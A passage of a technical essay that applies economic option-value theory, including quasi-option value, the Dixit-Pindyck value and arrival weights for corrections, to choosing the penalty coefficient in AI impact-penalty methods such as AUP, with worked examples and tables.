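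A designer uses the two numbers for different decisions. Suppose the principals can commission a review of what they want at a cost of 1.5. In the meadow example, the review is worth only 1.16 to them, so they shouldn't commission it. But if the review is going ahead anyway, the right charge on the agent is still 2.16.

### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment have their own concept of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can put off an investment holds something like a financial call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Dixit and Pindyck calculate the value of being able to postpone as the opportunity's value when the firm can invest now or later, with news arriving in between, minus its value when the firm must invest now or never.

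For the meadow, the opportunity to build is worth 12.56 if the company can wait for news. If it had to decide now or never, it would build and get 11.4, since never building is worth only 5 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 9.32. The difference, 1.16, is the Dixit-Pindyck value. It is 1 less than the quasi-option value because it also subtracts the cost of postponing, since a company that waits earns 5 instead of 6 this period.

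Dixit and Pindyck's example shows the same gap. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next period on they will sell permanently for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 600 and waiting to see the price is worth 772.7, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is about 173. The 2015 finance paper calculates the quasi-option value for the same factory. A firm that had to commit now to building next period would get 545.5, so the quasi-option value is 772.7 − 545.5, or about 227. The two values differ by about 55, which is what the firm loses by waiting a period without news.

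Economists disagreed for several years about whether the two concepts are the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are formally equivalent. He hoped this would give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results on financial options. His proof subtracts the value of the opportunity without learning from its value with learning and cancels the terms they share. The terms cancel only if the planner would wait in both cases, but in the meadow example she would wait with learning and build without it.

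Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's claim and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing without new information. For the meadow, these are 2.16 and −1. According to the 2015 finance paper, Fisher later conceded that the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value agree only in special cases.

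Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that each side had overlooked a case. Fisher considered a planner who would hold off even without news, while Mensink and Requate considered one who would go ahead. The two values are equal in Fisher's case, provided the alternative to acting now is worth the same in both calculations. In the meadow example, this happens when the plant is useful with probability 0.8. Without news, the company would keep the meadow for good, and both values are 1.08. So the concepts differ, but Fisher's equivalence holds for some decisions.

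The next table goes back to a probability of 0.4 and varies only the payoff from building this period. The payoff from building next period is always 6. A payoff of 4 might reflect construction costs.

| Building pays now | Building now is worth | Right choice with learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | wait | 2.16 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
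| 6 | 11.4 | wait | 2.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 6.5 | 11.9 | wait | 2.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 7.5 | 12.9 | build | 2.16 | 0 | 0 |

The finance paper criticises quasi-option value because it does not change when current benefits rise, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value falls by the same amount. The paper calls quasi-option value "too languid" a measure for judging immediate opportunities and recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for applied work. That is reasonable advice for an analyst who wants a single number for deciding whether to wait.

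But constancy is an advantage in a charge on an agent. The agent's reward already includes what building pays today, so a charge that fell as today's payoff rose would count that payoff twice. In the third row, the company should wait. If the designers charged the agent the Dixit-Pindyck value of 0.66, building would be worth 11.24 to it and waiting 10.4, so it would build. With a charge of 2.16, building would be worth 9.74, so the agent would wait.

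The paper also claims that Hanemann was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower bound on quasi-option value. Its counterexamples are cases like the first row, where the Dixit-Pindyck value is higher than the quasi-option value. But the paper assumes that Hanemann's value of information and the Dixit-Pindyck value are the same, which is false in the first row. Without news, the company would wait and build next period, which is worth 10.4. Dixit and Pindyck's comparison excludes this plan because its only options are building now and never building. The value of information includes the plan and comes to 2.16, so Hanemann's bound holds.

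Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how to use quasi-option value when starting from an ordinary cost-benefit calculation that compares acting now with never acting. For the meadow, this calculation favours building by 11.4 − 9.32 = 2.08. Traeger shows that the planner should compare this figure with the sum of the quasi-option value and a "simple option value", the value of being able to act later even without new information. Here the simple option value is 10.4 − 9.32 = 1.08, so the sum is 3.24.

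The right charge therefore depends on which alternative the agent considers. If the agent plans ahead and knows it could still build next period, the charge should be 2.16. If it treats the choice as now or never, the charge should be 3.24. An agent trained over many steps usually plans ahead in this way, since it can take the same action later in the episode, but a designer should check whether it does so for opportunities it sees only once.

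### Misunderstandings about quasi-option value

Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note replied to A. Myrick Freeman, who had questioned whether quasi-option value is always positive. They attributed the disagreement to confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preservation. In the last row of the table above, waiting is worth 12.56 and building 12.9, so the net benefit of waiting is −0.34 even though the report is coming. The quasi-option value is still 2.16. A designer who confused the two would set a negative charge here, which would reward the agent for building.

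They also agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis of the decision. It isn't a separate benefit that an analyst can estimate independently and add to the others, as she might add the value people place on a species merely existing. It corrects the common mistake of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages when the decision can wait. Applying it to a planner who hasn't made that mistake does harm. Suppose building yields 7.5 now and the planner already expects the report. She rightly builds, since building is worth 12.9 and waiting is worth 12.56. If a charge of 2.16 is then subtracted, building is worth only 10.74 to her and she wrongly waits. An agent whose training already prepared it for corrections would make the same error if its designers added the full charge.

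Fisher and Hanemann also addressed the objection that information usually has to be paid for and doesn't just arrive with time. They agreed, but thought the argument still held. The cost matters when deciding whether to obtain the information, but the information still makes waiting more attractive if the planner is going to have it.

The two-period model leaves out things that matter for a real agent, such as news that may arrive at any time or be only partly reliable. Waiting can also cause irreversible loss, as when pollution builds up in a lake while a regulator waits for better data.

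## Step two: how arrival rate and discounting change that worth

In the meadow example, the research team's report came either before the company's second decision or too late to use. Suppose instead that it comes in time with probability q. If it does, the company earns 8.4 next period on average, and if it doesn't, the company builds and earns 6. Waiting is then worth 5 + γ(6 + 2.4q), while building now is still worth 6 + 6γ. The company should therefore wait when

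2.4 × q × γ > 1

This condition is calculated from the invented example, not taken from the economics papers. With γ at 0.9, it holds when q is above about 0.46. If the report is certain to come in time, it holds when γ is above about 0.42. Speed of learning (q) and patience (γ) matter only through their product, so a company with q at 0.5 and γ at 0.9 has the same quasi-option value, 1.08, as one with q at 0.9 and γ at 0.5. For both companies, waiting is better by 0.08.

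The 2.4 gain from learning depends on how accurate the report is. Suppose the team calls the plant useful in 80% of the cases where it is and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. A company that keeps the meadow only after a favourable report earns 0.32 × 12 + 0.56 × 6 = 7.2 next period, so the gain halves to 1.2. A later report would lower the weight on this gain. With γ at 0.9, waiting is now worthwhile only if q is above about 0.93.

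### A correction that may come at any step

An agent usually has many steps ahead of it, and nobody knows when a correction will arrive. Let p be the chance that it arrives at the next step, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and let G be the gain from learning, valued at the moment of arrival. The open option is worth wG today, where the arrival weight w is the expected discount factor at the time the correction arrives.

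The weight follows from looking one step ahead. After that step, which costs a factor of γ, the correction has arrived with probability p and the agent can use the whole gain. Otherwise the agent is back where it started, and the weight is w again. So w = γ(p + (1 − p)w), which gives

w = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

In continuous time, with arrival rate μ and discount rate r, the same reasoning gives w = μ/(μ + r). The mathematics is standard, but its application to corrections is derived here, not taken from the impact-penalty papers.

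| Discount factor γ | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The entries are nearly equal along each diagonal because w depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to 1 − γ. If γ is the probability that the process continues at each step, w is the probability that the correction arrives before the process ends. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the correction and the end of the process are about equally likely to come first.

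The table also shows that precision in p matters most when corrections are rare relative to the agent's horizon, because a tenfold error in p then produces a nearly tenfold error in the weight. When corrections are more frequent, the effect is much smaller. At γ = 0.999, for example, mistaking p = 0.01 for p = 0.1 changes the weight only from 0.91 to 0.99.

A designer can compare w × G directly with the benefit of an irreversible action if that benefit is a single payment, such as the time saved by a shortcut that the agent can take only now. Often the action pays a little at every step, like clearing a path that the robot uses all day. If it pays c per step, waiting costs c at each step until the correction comes. The expected discounted number of these steps is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which has the same denominator as w. Waiting for the correction therefore beats acting now when

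γ × p × G > c

This is the meadow condition again, with p in place of q. It assumes that G counts everything from the correction onwards.

### A correction on a known date

Some corrections arrive on a known date. If the owner will return in T steps and will certainly say what she wants, the weight is γ^T. The next table compares a known date with a random one that has the same average, using γ = 0.99.

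| Average wait in steps | Known date | Random date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |

The random date always has the higher weight, because arriving early raises the discounted value more than arriving late by the same amount lowers it. The ratio between the two weights grows with the wait. In the last row, a random correction has nearly a one in ten chance of coming within the first hundred steps, while the scheduled one has none. A designer who knows only that corrections come about every thousand steps, and puts 1,000 into the formula for a known date, will understate the weight by a factor of about two thousand.

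The weight on a scheduled correction also rises as its date approaches. With a review every hundred steps, the weight is 0.37 just after one review and 0.99 one step before the next. A random correction with a constant p has the same weight at every step.

Reviews can also fail to settle the question. If a review every T steps settles it with probability s, the weight just after a review is sγ^T / (1 − (1 − s)γ^T). For reviews a hundred steps apart, the weight falls from 0.37 if every review succeeds to 0.22 if each has a half chance of success.

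### What the weight assumes

The formula for w assumes a single correction that settles everything. *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* gives some theoretical support for that assumption, but less for the rest of the formula. In its model, a decision maker can choose any source of information at a cost that depends on how informative it is, and the best choice is a signal that arrives at a random time and is precise enough to act on at once. But as time passes without a signal, the decision maker looks for more precise and less frequent signals, so the arrival rate doesn't stay constant. The best signal also confirms what the decision maker already believed, whereas an option gets its worth from corrections that overturn the plan.

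The calculation is harder if corrections arrive in parts, because the agent may do better to act after the first part than to wait for the rest. Using the average time to a complete answer would undervalue an early partial answer.

The formula also assumes a constant p, so a long silence doesn't change how much longer the agent should expect to wait for the correction. *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, by Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda, describes this using the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens at the next instant given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard rate is constant only when the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the continuous version of a fixed chance per step. Human reviewers may well behave differently. If they object to something soon after seeing it or not at all, the hazard rate falls with each step of silence, and the weight falls with it.

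Finally, the option may lose its worth before the correction arrives. If the cat has a chance h per step of breaking the vase, preserving the vase helps only if it survives until then, so γ(1 − h) replaces γ in the formula. With γ at 0.99 and both p and h at 0.01, the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.33. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derive the continuous version for a firm whose investment opportunity may suddenly become worthless. The rate at which this happens is added to the discount rate, so w becomes μ/(μ + r + h).

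An option can also gain worth while it stays open, as a tract of wilderness does when others disappear. If G grows by 0.5% per step, the weight in the same example (without the cat) rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

### Why heavier discounting does not always favour acting

For a fixed G, a higher discount rate always lowers the arrival weight. In the meadow example, this means that more impatient decision makers should act sooner, because building brings benefits from the first period and has no upfront cost. This may not hold when an action has an upfront cost and its benefits come later, because a higher discount rate then also lowers the value of acting.

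In McDonald and Siegel's model, the effect of changing the rate depends heavily on what is held constant. A government can build a canal through Everglades National Park at any time, at a fixed cost F. The canal would be worth V, the present value of all its future net benefits. V fluctuates randomly, and the best rule is to build once V reaches some multiple of F. The first row of the table is McDonald and Siegel's own example, with a yearly variance of 0.02 in the growth of V. The other two rows apply their formula with the same variance.

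| Interest rate | Expected yearly growth of V | Build when V reaches | Worth of the option when V = F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.00 × F | 0.25 × F |
| 5% | 0 | 1.56 × F | 0.16 × F |
| 5% | 3% | 3.22 × F | 0.41 × F |

In the second row the growth rate of V stays at zero. The higher interest rate discounts later payoffs more heavily, so the option is worth less and the government builds sooner. In the third row the growth rate of V rises with the interest rate, keeping the gap between them at two percentage points. The option is worth more, and the government builds later. A fixed gap is the usual assumption for options on shares, where it corresponds to the dividend rate. McDonald and Siegel find a fixed growth rate more interesting for real projects, since a change in interest rates is no particular reason for a canal's value to grow faster.

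Both comparisons use the same V, but V is a present value, so it falls when the interest rate rises. McDonald and Siegel mention this effect and set it aside, although it can reverse the result. Suppose the canal yields average net benefits of 0.05 × F a year for ever. At an interest rate of 2%, V is 2.5 × F, above the threshold of 2 × F, so the government builds. At 5%, V is only F, below the threshold of 1.56 × F, so the government waits. If V had stayed at 1.8 × F, the government would have waited at 2% and built at 5%.

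*Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2004) combines the two effects in a model with learning. A firm can build a plant now or wait one period for a signal about demand. It should build now only if the expected profit is positive and the growth in expected profit from waiting is below the interest rate. Chetty compares this to the old rule of cutting a growing tree when its growth falls below the return available elsewhere.

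The table below uses payoffs from one of Chetty's illustrations. The plant costs 100 and brings in 140 one period later if demand is good and 80 if it is bad. Two assumptions that don't come from Chetty keep the arithmetic simple. The signal reveals demand completely, and the firm is 95% sure that demand is good.

| Interest rate | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit after waiting | Growth from waiting | Best choice |
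|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 35.4 | 3% | wait |
| 10% | 24.5 | 25.9 | 6% | build now |
| 35% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 138% | wait |
| 45% | −5.5 | 0 | none | never build |

The profit after waiting is in next period's money. This firm builds immediately only at interest rates between about 3.5% and 28.5%. Below that range, waiting a period costs too little to justify building before the news arrives. Above it, the plant barely pays on average, so avoiding a mistake is worth more than starting early. Chetty shows that total investment across many such firms first rises and then falls as the interest rate goes up, and that it peaks at a higher rate when firms have more to learn.

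The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. Chetty cites studies of industries from mining to real estate which find that firms change when they invest as interest rates change, but he says these studies don't show how much this matters for the economy as a whole. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) derive a similar relationship from a different model and report evidence for it.

Most of the irreversible actions in the impact-penalty experiments are shortcuts that bring their benefit almost at once, like building on the meadow, so heavier discounting favours taking them. A robot that has to spend an hour knocking down a wall to shorten its later trips is closer to Chetty's firm. If it discounts heavily enough, it will leave the wall alone even without a penalty.

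### The agent's discount factor and its principals'

The discount factor used to train an agent seldom reflects anyone's considered view of how much the future matters. For example, Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in the gridworlds partly because the auxiliary values are hard to learn at higher settings. Using the same number in the arrival weight treats it as a judgement about how much a later correction is worth.

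An agent can discount a future correction much more heavily than a person would. Suppose each step lasts one minute and a correction is due tomorrow, 1,440 steps away. With γ at 0.996, the agent halves the value of a reward roughly every three hours, so it gives the correction a weight of about 0.003. A person who discounts at 3% a year gives it a weight of 0.9999. If the correction comes at a random time, one day away on average, the agent's weight is 0.15 and the person's is still almost 1. Shortening the steps from a minute to ten seconds without changing γ makes the agent discount six times as fast per hour.

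The weight in the penalty should use the principals' discount factor, because they are the ones who lose an option when the agent closes it. In the meadow example, suppose the company's γ is 0.9 but the agent that manages the meadow was trained with 0.4. To the agent, building now is worth 8.4 and waiting is worth 7.4. A penalty based on the agent's discount factor is 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, which lowers the value of building to 7.44, so the agent builds even though the company would rather wait. A penalty based on the company's discount factor is 2.4 × 0.9 = 2.16, which lowers the value of building to 6.24, so the agent waits.

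This correction is only partial. It works in the meadow because the learning-blind agent expects the same payoff next period whether it builds now or later, so its discounting doesn't affect the comparison. When the two plans have different later payoffs, discounting also distorts that difference, and the penalty for lost options doesn't correct it.

One objection is that γ may represent a real chance that the agent's task ends at any step, and a correction that comes afterwards is no use to that agent. But the correction may still be useful to the principals, who can give the meadow or the vase to another agent or deal with it themselves. The weight should therefore include the chance that the option itself becomes worthless (h in the earlier formula), not the chance that the agent's task ends.

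The weight also depends on whether the designer counts corrections that arrive after the episode ends. In a gridworld with 20 steps, γ at 0.996 and p at 0.01, the weight is 0.17 without those corrections and 0.71 with them. The lower figure is right only if nobody has any use for the crate or the vase after step 20.

The future-task method adds a complication because it treats 1 − γ as the chance that a new task begins. If the agent also learns from the new task what its principals want next, then 1 − γ is both an arrival rate and a discount, and a lower γ means the agent learns this sooner. A lower γ weakens the case for keeping options open if it represents impatience, but strengthens it if it represents more frequent new tasks. A designer has to decide which of these γ represents before using it in a formula for w.

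At the principals' discount rate, w is close to 1 for almost any correction that an agent is likely to receive. At 3% a year, a correction that takes a month on average has a weight of 0.998, and one that takes ten years on average has a weight of 0.77. Slow learning therefore reduces the penalty on a one-off action very little, unless the option is likely to disappear in the meantime. Slow learning matters much more for actions that give a reward at every step, because the condition γpG > c depends directly on p, however patient the principals are. A review process that is ten times slower needs ten times the gain from learning to justify the same loss from waiting.

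### When faster learning or greater risk brings action forward

A higher arrival rate p makes waiting more attractive, but it also makes the wait shorter. Suppose that clearing the vase from its path would save the robot c = 0.02 per step, that the gain from learning is G = 5 and that γ is 0.99. The robot should wait if γpG > c, which here means if p is above about 0.004. With p at 0.001, it should break the vase at once. With p at 0.01, it should wait for the owner to say whether she wants the vase, which takes a hundred steps on average. With p at 0.1, it should also wait, but only for about ten steps. In both of the cases where it waits, the robot clears the path if she turns out not to want the vase.

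Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, find a related effect when information arrives gradually. In their model, a planner decides when to pay a sunk cost to cut emissions once and for all. The cost of each unit of pollution trends either up or down, at the same rate in either case, and she learns which by watching the cost as it fluctuates at random around the trend. When the two possible trends are further apart, she can distinguish them sooner, and in their numerical results she acts earlier on average. Larger fluctuations make the trend harder to see, and she acts later.

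Both changes count as greater uncertainty, but they have opposite effects on how fast she learns. The averages cover only the cases in which she eventually acts. Widely separated trends also make her more likely to conclude early that she should never cut emissions.

Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda study uncertainty about when a market will start to decline. A firm can pay 7,000 to enter a market in which profits start at 625 and grow by 5% a year until some unknown date, then decline at the same rate. The interest rate is also 5%. When they raise the variance of that date from 5 to 8 to 40 and keep its average at 2, the best time to enter, if the market is still growing, gets earlier, from 0.58 to 0.56 to 0.2.

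The hazard rate, which is the chance that the decline comes at the next moment given that it hasn't come yet, explains this. A firm deciding whether to enter now or a moment later cares about bad news that might come just after it has paid, because good news wouldn't make it regret paying. With a larger variance, the decline tends to come either very early or very late. If it hasn't come after a short time, it is less likely to come at the next moment, so the firm has less reason to wait. As the variance increases, the worth of the investment opportunity rises from 560 to 627 and then falls to 598, so greater risk doesn't always make an option more valuable either.

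Corrections could follow a similar pattern. If the principals review an agent's plan when it is submitted and rarely return to it, a short pause captures most of the benefit of waiting. An agent that used the average time to a correction to infer a constant arrival rate would wait much longer than it should.

Greater uncertainty can also make waiting less worthwhile. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda summarise a 1996 model by Bar-Ilan and Strange in which a project takes time to complete and the firm can abandon it. A firm that delays may have nothing ready if conditions turn out very good, while a firm that starts can limit its losses by abandoning the project if they turn out bad. More uncertainty makes the good outcomes better without making the bad ones much worse, so the firm may start earlier. The comparable case for an agent is a long task that it can stop partway and whose early steps do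 little that is irreversible.

In other cases, waiting itself closes options. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two conflicting effects of expected learning when pollution accumulates. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less now, because the pollution might be impossible to undo, but may also want to invest less in pollution control, because the money can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

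An agent faces the same conflict if it has to cut through a wall to stop a leak that is slowly ruining the floor. A charge for the wall alone would make it wait for instructions while the floor gets worse. The gain from learning should be estimated separately for the wall and the floor, each with its own arrival weight, and the charge on cutting should be the wall's weighted gain minus the floor's. If the floor's is larger, the charge is negative, and the prospect of a correction is a reason to cut now.

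## Step three: turning the worth into a penalty coefficient

The penalty on an action should equal what the action costs the agent's principals, apart from anything the reward function already counts. Breaking a vase can cost them a later use for it that they don't yet know about. That loss is the weighted gain from learning, w × G. Breaking it can also hurt them whatever they learn, for instance if flying glass cuts someone. With H for this expected damage,

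charge = H + w × G

An impact penalty takes λ × D from the agent's reward. From here on, D is the measured penalty, the number that AUP or another measure gives the action before the coefficient multiplies it. Setting the two equal gives

λ = (H + w × G) / D

This rule is derived from the economics of the last two steps and is not a result in the impact-penalty papers. H and G are amounts of reward, while D is in whatever units the measure uses, and most of the difficulty in applying the rule comes from D.

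### Harm that learning cannot undo

The charge has to include H even when no learning is expected. Suppose a factory robot could save a few seconds by knocking over a worker, and nobody will ever revise its reward function. The arrival weight w is then zero, so a charge of w × G alone would also be zero. The robot would take the shortcut, even though the worker gets hurt whether or not a correction ever comes.

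The 2022 model by Turner and colleagues supports this. When the correction is infinitely far away, the agent should maximise the average of all the reward functions its principals might have. An injury scores badly in that average, since almost any principal would mind it. A hand-written reward function that leaves out the worker doesn't contain this information, so the designer has to add it.

Their experiments also suggest that an action can carry a large charge for expected damage and only a small one for lost options. Turner and colleagues scored agents as if each learned its true objective at step 10 of a gridworld episode, and compared an AUP agent with one that had no penalty. In Options, which has a crate, AUP did better for 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In Damage, which has a pacing person, it did better for only 49%, and the median difference was about zero. But when the true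 objective deducted 2 for the mistake, AUP's advantage was large in both environments (472 and 495). The paper doesn't explain why the two environments differ. One possible reason is that few random objectives depend on whether the person is still there, so bumping into them closes few options. In that case, the argument against bumping into them would be almost entirely about expected damage.

The usual measures may also give such an action a low D. *Be Considerate* objects that they cover only the agent's own future abilities, and cites Stuart Russell's example of a robot that kills everyone standing between it and a cup of coffee. If an action has an H of 5 and a D of 0.01, λ would have to be 500, which would stop the robot from doing almost anything else. Dividing H by D makes sense only when the measure rises with the harm. Otherwise, it is better to subtract H from the reward directly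 and use λ only for w × G.

A chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues shows what happens when the penalty doesn't track harm. An AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. In a version with invented numbers, two reactions each earn 10, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other three tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne of waste, the AI chooses the poison reaction at any positive λ below 10, because it releases less mass, and shuts the plant down above 10. If the penalty is instead 8 per tonne of poison, the poison reaction is worth 2 and the oxygen reaction 10, so the AI chooses oxygen.

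Where the reward function already penalizes a harm, the designer should leave that harm out of H. Otherwise the agent pays for it twice.

### A worked case

In this invented example, an agent can take a shortcut that breaks an object. When the correction arrives, the agent will do one more job. A default job is always available and is worth 1. Another job needs the object and is worth 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

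Without news, the agent would do the default job, because the other job is worth only 0.8 on average. With news, it would do the better job each time, worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average. The gain from learning is 0.4. If the object is broken, the agent does the default job and the news is useless.

This example uses the AUP gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996 and, for now, treats it as the principals' own. If the correction has a 0.01 chance of arriving at each step, w is about 0.71 and the charge, 0.4w, is about 0.285. The agent should break the object only if the shortcut gains more than that. If the measure assigns breaking it a D of 0.5 and there is no expected damage, λ = 0.285 / 0.5, or about 0.57.

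The next table varies the arrival rate. Its last column adds an expected damage of 0.1, such as a one-in-ten chance of a harm of size 1.

| Chance of a correction per step | Arrival weight w | λ, no expected damage | λ, expected damage 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Because w can't exceed 1, learning alone never justifies a λ above 0.8 in this case. A designer who wants a higher value needs another reason for it.

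Expected damage can also include a lost use. If the probability that the object job is valuable rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the job is worth 1.6 on average. The principals would then choose it even if they learned nothing more, so breaking the object loses them 0.6 whether or not they learn more. The gain from learning is only 0.2. If the reward function includes only the default job, the 0.6 belongs in H, discounted to the time when the job starts. With the same arrival time as before, the charge is 0.71 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.57, and λ is 1.14. Leaving out the 0.6 would give a λ of 0.29, although the object is now more likely to be needed.

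### What the published coefficient implies

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how often corrections would have to arrive to justify a given λ. The default λ in the 2019 AUP paper is 0.67. With the numbers of the worked case, the penalty for breaking the object is 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335. Dividing by the gain of 0.4 gives an arrival weight of 0.84, which at γ = 0.996 means a correction arrives with a probability of about 0.021 per step, or about once every 48 steps. Turner and colleagues didn't choose 0.67 for this reason, but a designer who copies it for a situation like this one is acting as if corrections came that often.

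The implied rate is very sensitive to D. If D were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the same λ would imply a correction every 123 steps. If D were 0.6, the charge would be 0.402, more than the whole gain from learning, so no arrival rate could justify it.

The right D depends on the measure, and 0.5 suits relative reachability better than AUP with random goals. Suppose the agent's world has 40 possible configurations and the object is intact in 20 of them. Breaking it puts those 20 out of reach, so if distances don't matter, relative reachability gives a D of 0.5. AUP instead measures how well the agent could still pursue each auxiliary reward. If each goal assigns every configuration a random reward between 0 and 1, a patient agent goes to the best one it can reach and stays there. The best of 40 random numbers averages 0.976 and the best of 20 averages 0.952, so breaking the object reduces the agent's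 ability by only about 2.4%.

With a D of 0.024, the right λ is about 12. That is too high to use, because in the 2019 formula the agent never finishes its task once λ is above 1. A λ of 0.67 now gives a penalty of only 0.016, which implies a correction about every 6,000 steps. The estimate is rough because it ignores distances and everything else in the gridworlds, but it suggests that using random goals makes the penalty too small for losses that matter to only some purposes.

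A designer can avoid much of this problem by choosing better auxiliary goals. In the worked case, the goals could be the possible later jobs, weighted by how likely the principals are to want them. The measure would then be the drop in the average value of the best later job, from 1.4 to 1. D is 0.4, the same as the gain from learning, so λ equals w, or 0.71, and the charge is still 0.285. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. The designer still has to set the weights well, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty over objectives is itself hard to specify.

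Weighting also helps when one coefficient has to cover many actions. Suppose the agent could break a second object that also has a D of 0.5 but for which the gain from learning is only 0.05. The right λ for that object alone is 0.07, so using the first object's coefficient of 0.57 would protect it eight times too strongly. If the weights make D proportional to the gain, the same λ is right for both objects.

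### Units and scaling

If designers multiply the task reward by ten, a penalty that used to stop the agent may no longer do so. According to the first proposition in the appendix of the AUP paper, if the new reward is c times the old one plus a constant, multiplying λ by c leaves the best policy unchanged. The rule for λ makes this adjustment automatically because H and G are amounts of reward. In the worked case with all rewards ten times as large, the gain from learning is 4 and λ is 5.7.

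The added constant is harmless in the proposition because the agent collects it at every step forever, whatever it does. But if the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, a small bonus per step rewards the agent for staying away from the goal, and adjusting λ doesn't correct that.

The right λ also depends on how the auxiliary rewards are measured. In the 2019 formula, the Scale term makes D a fraction of the agent's total ability, so λ is the penalty for losing all of it. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same number has no effect, because the number cancels. Adding a constant does matter, because it raises the scale without changing the differences in attainable value. At γ = 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to each attainable value. If these values averaged 200 before, the scale is now 2.25 times as large. In the worked case, D falls from 0.5 to 0.22, and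 λ has to rise from 0.57 to 1.28 to keep the penalty the same.

Turner and colleagues mention another scale that avoids this, the penalty of some mild action. Added constants then cancel as well. D becomes a multiple of that penalty, and λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for one mild action, which designers may find easier to judge than the amount to subtract for losing everything.

Because the scale depends on the agent's situation, a constant λ penalizes equal losses differently. Suppose the agent's average attainable value is 200 and an action reduces it by 20, so D is 0.1. Later, after other losses, the average is 100 and another action reduces it by 20, so D is 0.2 and the penalty doubles. That is right if options become more valuable as they become scarce. If the gain from learning is the same both times, the second penalty is too large.

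Some versions omit the scale. In their 2022 experiments, Turner and colleagues averaged the changes in attainable value over 20 auxiliary rewards and set λ to 0.01. The resulting penalty is harsher than with the scale and a λ of 0.67, even though 0.01 is 67 times smaller. Attainable values can be as high as 250 at this discount factor. If they average 200, an action that reduces the agent's ability by a tenth changes them by 20 on average, and the penalty is 0.2. The experimenters also multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, so standing on the goal earned 0.004 per step, at most 0.08 over a 20-step episode. Under the 2019 formula, the penalty for the same loss is 0.067 when the goal is worth 1.

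Without a scale, the discount factor also changes D. Lowering γ from 0.996 to 0.99 cuts the highest possible attainable value from 250 to 100. A permanent loss of a tenth of the agent's ability then scores up to 10 instead of 25, and λ has to be 2.5 times as high to keep the penalty the same. The same warning applies to the final value of 0.1 in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

According to Lindner and colleagues, λ has to convert units whenever the measure isn't already a kind of utility. They also interpret λ another way: the designer limits total impact, and λ is the value at which the agent just stays within that limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) seems closer to this approach. It extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and replaces the fixed λ with one calibrated during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. With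 a limit, the designer doesn't have to convert units, but somebody still has to decide how many violations are acceptable. That decision should depend on how soon mistakes are discovered, for the same reasons that a directly chosen λ does.

### Charging once or at every step

So far the agent has been penalized once for the broken object, as happens with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this baseline penalizes each transition only once. Baselines that go back to the start of the episode, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, keep penalizing the difference for as long as it lasts.

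If the agent expects the penalty to continue forever, a loss of D incurs a total penalty of λD(1 + γ + γ² + …), or λD / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.996, that is 250 times the charge for a single step, so λ in the worked case should be 0.57 / 250, or 0.0023. Keeping λ at 0.57 would charge the agent 71 for breaking an object that it should break for any gain above 0.285. With only 20 steps left in the episode, the total is about 19 times the single charge, and λ should be about 0.03. The right λ therefore depends on episode length under a baseline that repeats the charge at every step, but not under one that applies it once.

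The 2022 model contains a published coefficient of the repeated kind. For a correction that arrives with chance p at each step, Turner and colleagues prove that an agent solves the problem if it maximises the average reward minus

p / (1 − p) × (average loss of attainable value compared with never having acted)

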